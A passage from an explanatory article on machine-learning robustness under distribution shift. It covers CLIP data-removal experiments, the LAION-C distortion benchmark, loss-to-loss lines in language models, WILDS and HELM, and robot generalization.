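1. Take LAION-400M without its duplicates, about 200 million pairs, and add ImageNet's training pictures.
2. For each test drawing, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and note how similar it is, using the cosine between CLIP's image vectors.
3. Delete every LAION picture that is more similar to the drawing than that.
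4. Train a new CLIP model on the rest.

For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, every LAION picture with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6 would be removed. The remaining LAION data is then no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted 8.3 million training pictures that resembled those in ImageNet Sketch, and CLIP's accuracy on that test fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. When they deleted 5.7 million lookalikes for ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score would get only about 14% on the sketches, so most of CLIP's advantage survived. The researchers concluded that lookalikes were not the main explanation for that advantage.

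They also pointed out that the experiment left some drawings in place. Deleting sketches of dogs still leaves sketches of cats, and a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats may be able to combine the two. Removing every drawing would take a near-perfect classifier for drawings, and the team wasn't sure whether, for instance, a tattoo in a photograph should count as one.

### Removing every drawing

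A year later, much of the same team built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on most of these and tuned them strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures they accepted were of the right kind. At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION data, or 16 million pictures, were renditions, as were at least 6.4% of the data left after the 2023 deletions. The 2023 model had therefore still learned from millions of drawings and paintings.

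The team then trained CLIP on 57 million photographs alone and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. The scores below are averages over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, after the team removed any renditions from the photograph sets and any photographs from the rendition sets.

| Training data | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
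|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data included none. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, with no sign that more photographs would close the gap. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly low scores, at most 24.4% on ImageNet-R, for twelve models that had learned mainly from unlabelled ImageNet pictures.

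The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that their 2024 result "directly challenges" the earlier one. CLIP needs to have seen a lot of drawings, but none of them has to closely resemble the test drawing. This is close to Alec Radford's 2021 argument for broad training data.

Training on photographs still teaches a model something about drawings. A score of 17.8% is far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The photographs-only model also had as much effective robustness as the full LAION models on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Exposure to renditions therefore explains much of CLIP's gain on renditions but not its gain on unusual photographs. That second gain might also come from exposure, for example to odd angles and backgrounds, but this would be hard to check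 because nobody has clearly defined the kind of photograph that ImageNet-A contains.

### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

The Tübingen researchers had a similar worry about ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and digital damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked researchers not to train on the corruptions, but anyone who trains on web data now does so by default. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) still uses the old categories, testing how well models answer questions about pictures corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage.

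Li and colleagues designed six distortions for their new test that they thought were too strange to be common even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet test pictures from 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, which gave about 131,000 images. They tested 58 vision models, two chatbots that accept images, and 19 students. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class.

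| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Best model (EVA) | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: tiles made from other photographs | 28.0% | 42.8% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines: the picture redrawn in short strokes | 18.8% | 45.4% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched: blocks shifted sideways, colours separated | 20.8% | 65.1% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Checkerboard: alternate squares lightened and darkened | 23.4% | 80.1% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
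| Geometric shapes on top of the picture | 21.2% | 54.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers: pieces of other photographs on top | 7.0% | 36.5% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 19.9% | 54.1% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

This result is the best evidence against the view that large models recognise only what was in their training data. In 2018, people easily beat the best networks at recognising distorted pictures. Here, the best model beat the best people on average, on distortions it is very unlikely to have been trained on.

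The comparison with people is imperfect, though, because each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" column combines several people. EVA's lead also comes mostly from the checkerboard, stickers and shapes, while people were still ahead on mosaics and glitches. At the highest strength, stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models that still answer correctly are using what is left of the background. EVA was also trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which may have made covered objects more familiar to it.

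Among the modern models, a high ImageNet score was a poor predictor of performance on LAION-C. Models that scored between 85% and 90% on ImageNet scored between 36% and 68% on LAION-C. The distorted images still held enough information for models to score much higher. When the team fine-tuned one large CLIP-based model on the six distortions, its average score rose from 57% to 88%.

The group comes closest to explaining why it stayed in the 2024 paper, where Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that the study of domain generalization "mostly came to a halt" after web-scale models arrived, and urge the field to resume it. Funding may have made it easier to stay. Brendel received funding from a German Research Foundation programme called Robust Vision and from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for AI Safety, so it backed both people who left the subject and people who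 stayed.

### The same pattern in language models

In 2025 the Tübingen group looked for the language-model version of the line that Recht's and Taori's teams had found for images. Instead of accuracy, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. They found that a model's loss on one dataset, Lₓ, usually predicts its loss on another, L_y:

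L_y ≈ K · (Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that a model with the given training data could reach on the two datasets, and K and κ are fitted numbers. For example, if K and κ are both 1, Eₓ is 2, and E_y is 3, then a drop in loss from 3.5 to 3.0 on the first dataset would correspond to a drop from 4.5 to 4.0 on the second.

The team used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and varied one factor at a time. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way. Model size, optimizer settings and the length of text a model reads at once made almost no difference, and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, made only a small one. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which instead keeps a running summary of the text, had little effect.

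The results below are for models with about 420 million parameters, trained on either FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, or C4, a more general web collection.

| Model | Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

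All four models predict general text about equally well, but the ones trained on FineWeb-Edu do much better on the tests. At least two-thirds of that difference comes from MMLU, where their loss is a little over 2 and the C4 models' loss is above 5. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, the C4 models are slightly ahead. FineWeb-Edu therefore probably made exam questions more familiar to the models, much as LAION's drawings made ImageNet-R's images more familiar, rather than making the models better at unfamiliar material in general.

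Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise developers to focus on choosing data and to pick the architecture for efficiency. They had kept studying generalization while Schmidt's group built datasets, and the two groups reached much the same advice. The Mayilvahanan study is a less strict test of robustness than the image experiments, however, because it compared many collections of text without matched pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

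### WILDS: new hospitals, regions and users

A group led from Stanford studied distribution shift in practical applications. For *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues worked with specialists to assemble ten datasets from fields such as medicine, conservation and programming. Some datasets test a model on a setting absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. Others change the mix of groups and score the model on the group it handles worst.

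The team took care not to mistake a harder test for a distribution shift, as had partly happened with ImageNetV2. Where it had enough data, it trained a second model on a mixture that included examples from the new setting, then tested both models on that setting. Any gap between them must come from the training data, since the test is the same. The satellite result below uses this method. The other results compare performance on new data with performance on familiar data, or performance on the worst group with the average.

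| Task | Shift | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | New users, 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing computer code | New codebases | 75.4% | 67.9% |

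Training methods designed for distribution shift rarely helped. On the hospital task, three of them scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, all below the 70.3% from ordinary training. The clear exception was the toxic comments task, where a method that prioritizes the worst-performing group raised accuracy on that group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

WILDS includes only shifts that caused trouble, so it does not show how often real shifts do. Koh and colleagues looked at several others, including recognising objects in driving scenes from new places, but left them out because performance hardly dropped.

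### What pretraining fixed in WILDS

In 2021 members of the WILDS team, including Percy Liang of Stanford, joined Schmidt, Taori and Shankar to test a very wide range of models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the effect of pretraining depended on the task:

- On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet were clearly more robust than models trained from scratch.
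- On satellite pictures, pretrained models, including CLIP, stayed on the same line as the rest, so they gained no effective robustness.
- On tissue slides, there was no reliable line. Models that scored 95% on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new one. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the result more predictable.

The hospital result is the most worrying for anyone choosing a model, because the usual test can't distinguish a model that will work at a new hospital from one that will perform at about chance. Web-scale data did not solve this, at least for models used zero-shot, since DataComp's CLIP models all scored close to chance on these slides.

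Even the success on wildlife photographs owed little to web-scale data. Working with Schmidt, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues found in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) that pretraining on just 25,000 pictures gave a noticeable gain in robustness, even when the model was then fine-tuned on 129,000 wildlife photographs. Pretraining on pictures of objects helped as much as pretraining on pictures of animals, and more variety within each class made no difference. In preliminary tests, CLIP models were no more robust than models pretrained on ImageNet.

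Aleksander Mądry, whose MIT group had corrected ImageNetV2, worked with Benjamin Cohen-Wang and Joshua Vendrow on a rule for when to expect pretraining to improve robustness. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), they conclude that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to conditions missing from its fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases in that data. For example, if a model is fine-tuned on photographs in which nearly all cows stand on grass, pretraining may help it recognize cows at night, but won't stop it from treating grass as evidence of a cow, because grass predicts cows in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest combining pretraining with a small fine-tuning set cleared of such biases.

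Researchers still use WILDS to study distribution shift. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) uses the benchmark's wildlife and satellite images to test a new way of fine-tuning CLIP models.

### From WILDS to HELM

Liang's group moved to testing language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, which applies seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, calibration and robustness, to 16 core scenarios. A scenario is a task in a particular subject area and language. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and measurement, and listed important tests that were still missing.

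Like WILDS, HELM tests models in varied, practical settings, but it does not measure a shift from known training data. Judging by its design, this was partly a response to how language models had changed. A WILDS researcher controls the training data and knows which hospitals are absent from it. Outsiders usually can't tell what would be new to a company's language model, so the practical alternative is to test it in many situations and report several metrics for each.

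### Data that the web does not supply

Distribution shift remains a problem mostly in settings that depend on data people don't put online. Hospitals don't routinely publish labelled slides with every combination of stain and scanner, and few web pages contain night-time wildlife camera photos labelled by species. The toxic-comment task is an exception, since the web has plenty of comments. Its problem is closer to the biased data in Mądry's rule, which may be why a special training method worked there.

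Web-trained models can also fail at the connection between their parts. Many systems that answer questions about pictures join a vision network to a language model through an adapter, a small network that translates between them. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that such a system can fail to recognise a zebra if the adapter's training included no zebras, even when both parts have learned what a zebra is. *OODBench* (2026) reports a broader weakness in such systems. GPT-4o, already an old model by then, scored 86.7% on familiar material but 74.9% and 58.9% on two unfamiliar sets.

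Robots have an even greater shortage of data. A robot learns from recordings that pair camera images with arm movements, and people don't upload these the way they upload photographs. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model on the camera images without the instructions. Its loss on the training data was 0.13, not far from the 0.08 of a model that also got the instructions, because the scene often made the next action obvious. In a simulator that looked different, it succeeded almost 0% of the time. The low training loss had come largely from a visual shortcut, the same kind of failure that ImageNet-A was meant to expose in classifiers.

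In 2025, a robotics workshop in Los Angeles covered generalization to unfamiliar conditions. Schmidt gave the opening keynote and made his usual argument that CLIP's robustness came from its training data. Applying that lesson to robots means collecting data that doesn't yet exist. Huazhe Xu called his talk "Robot OOD Generalization Does Not Exist" (OOD means out-of-distribution). Other speakers wanted robots to cope better with situations their training data didn't cover. Andrea Bajcsy argued that robots need to respond appropriately to unfamiliar situations as well as detect them. Masha Itkina of the Toyota Research Institute called for reliable ways to detect failures in robots that work around people, where nobody can list every possible failure in advance.
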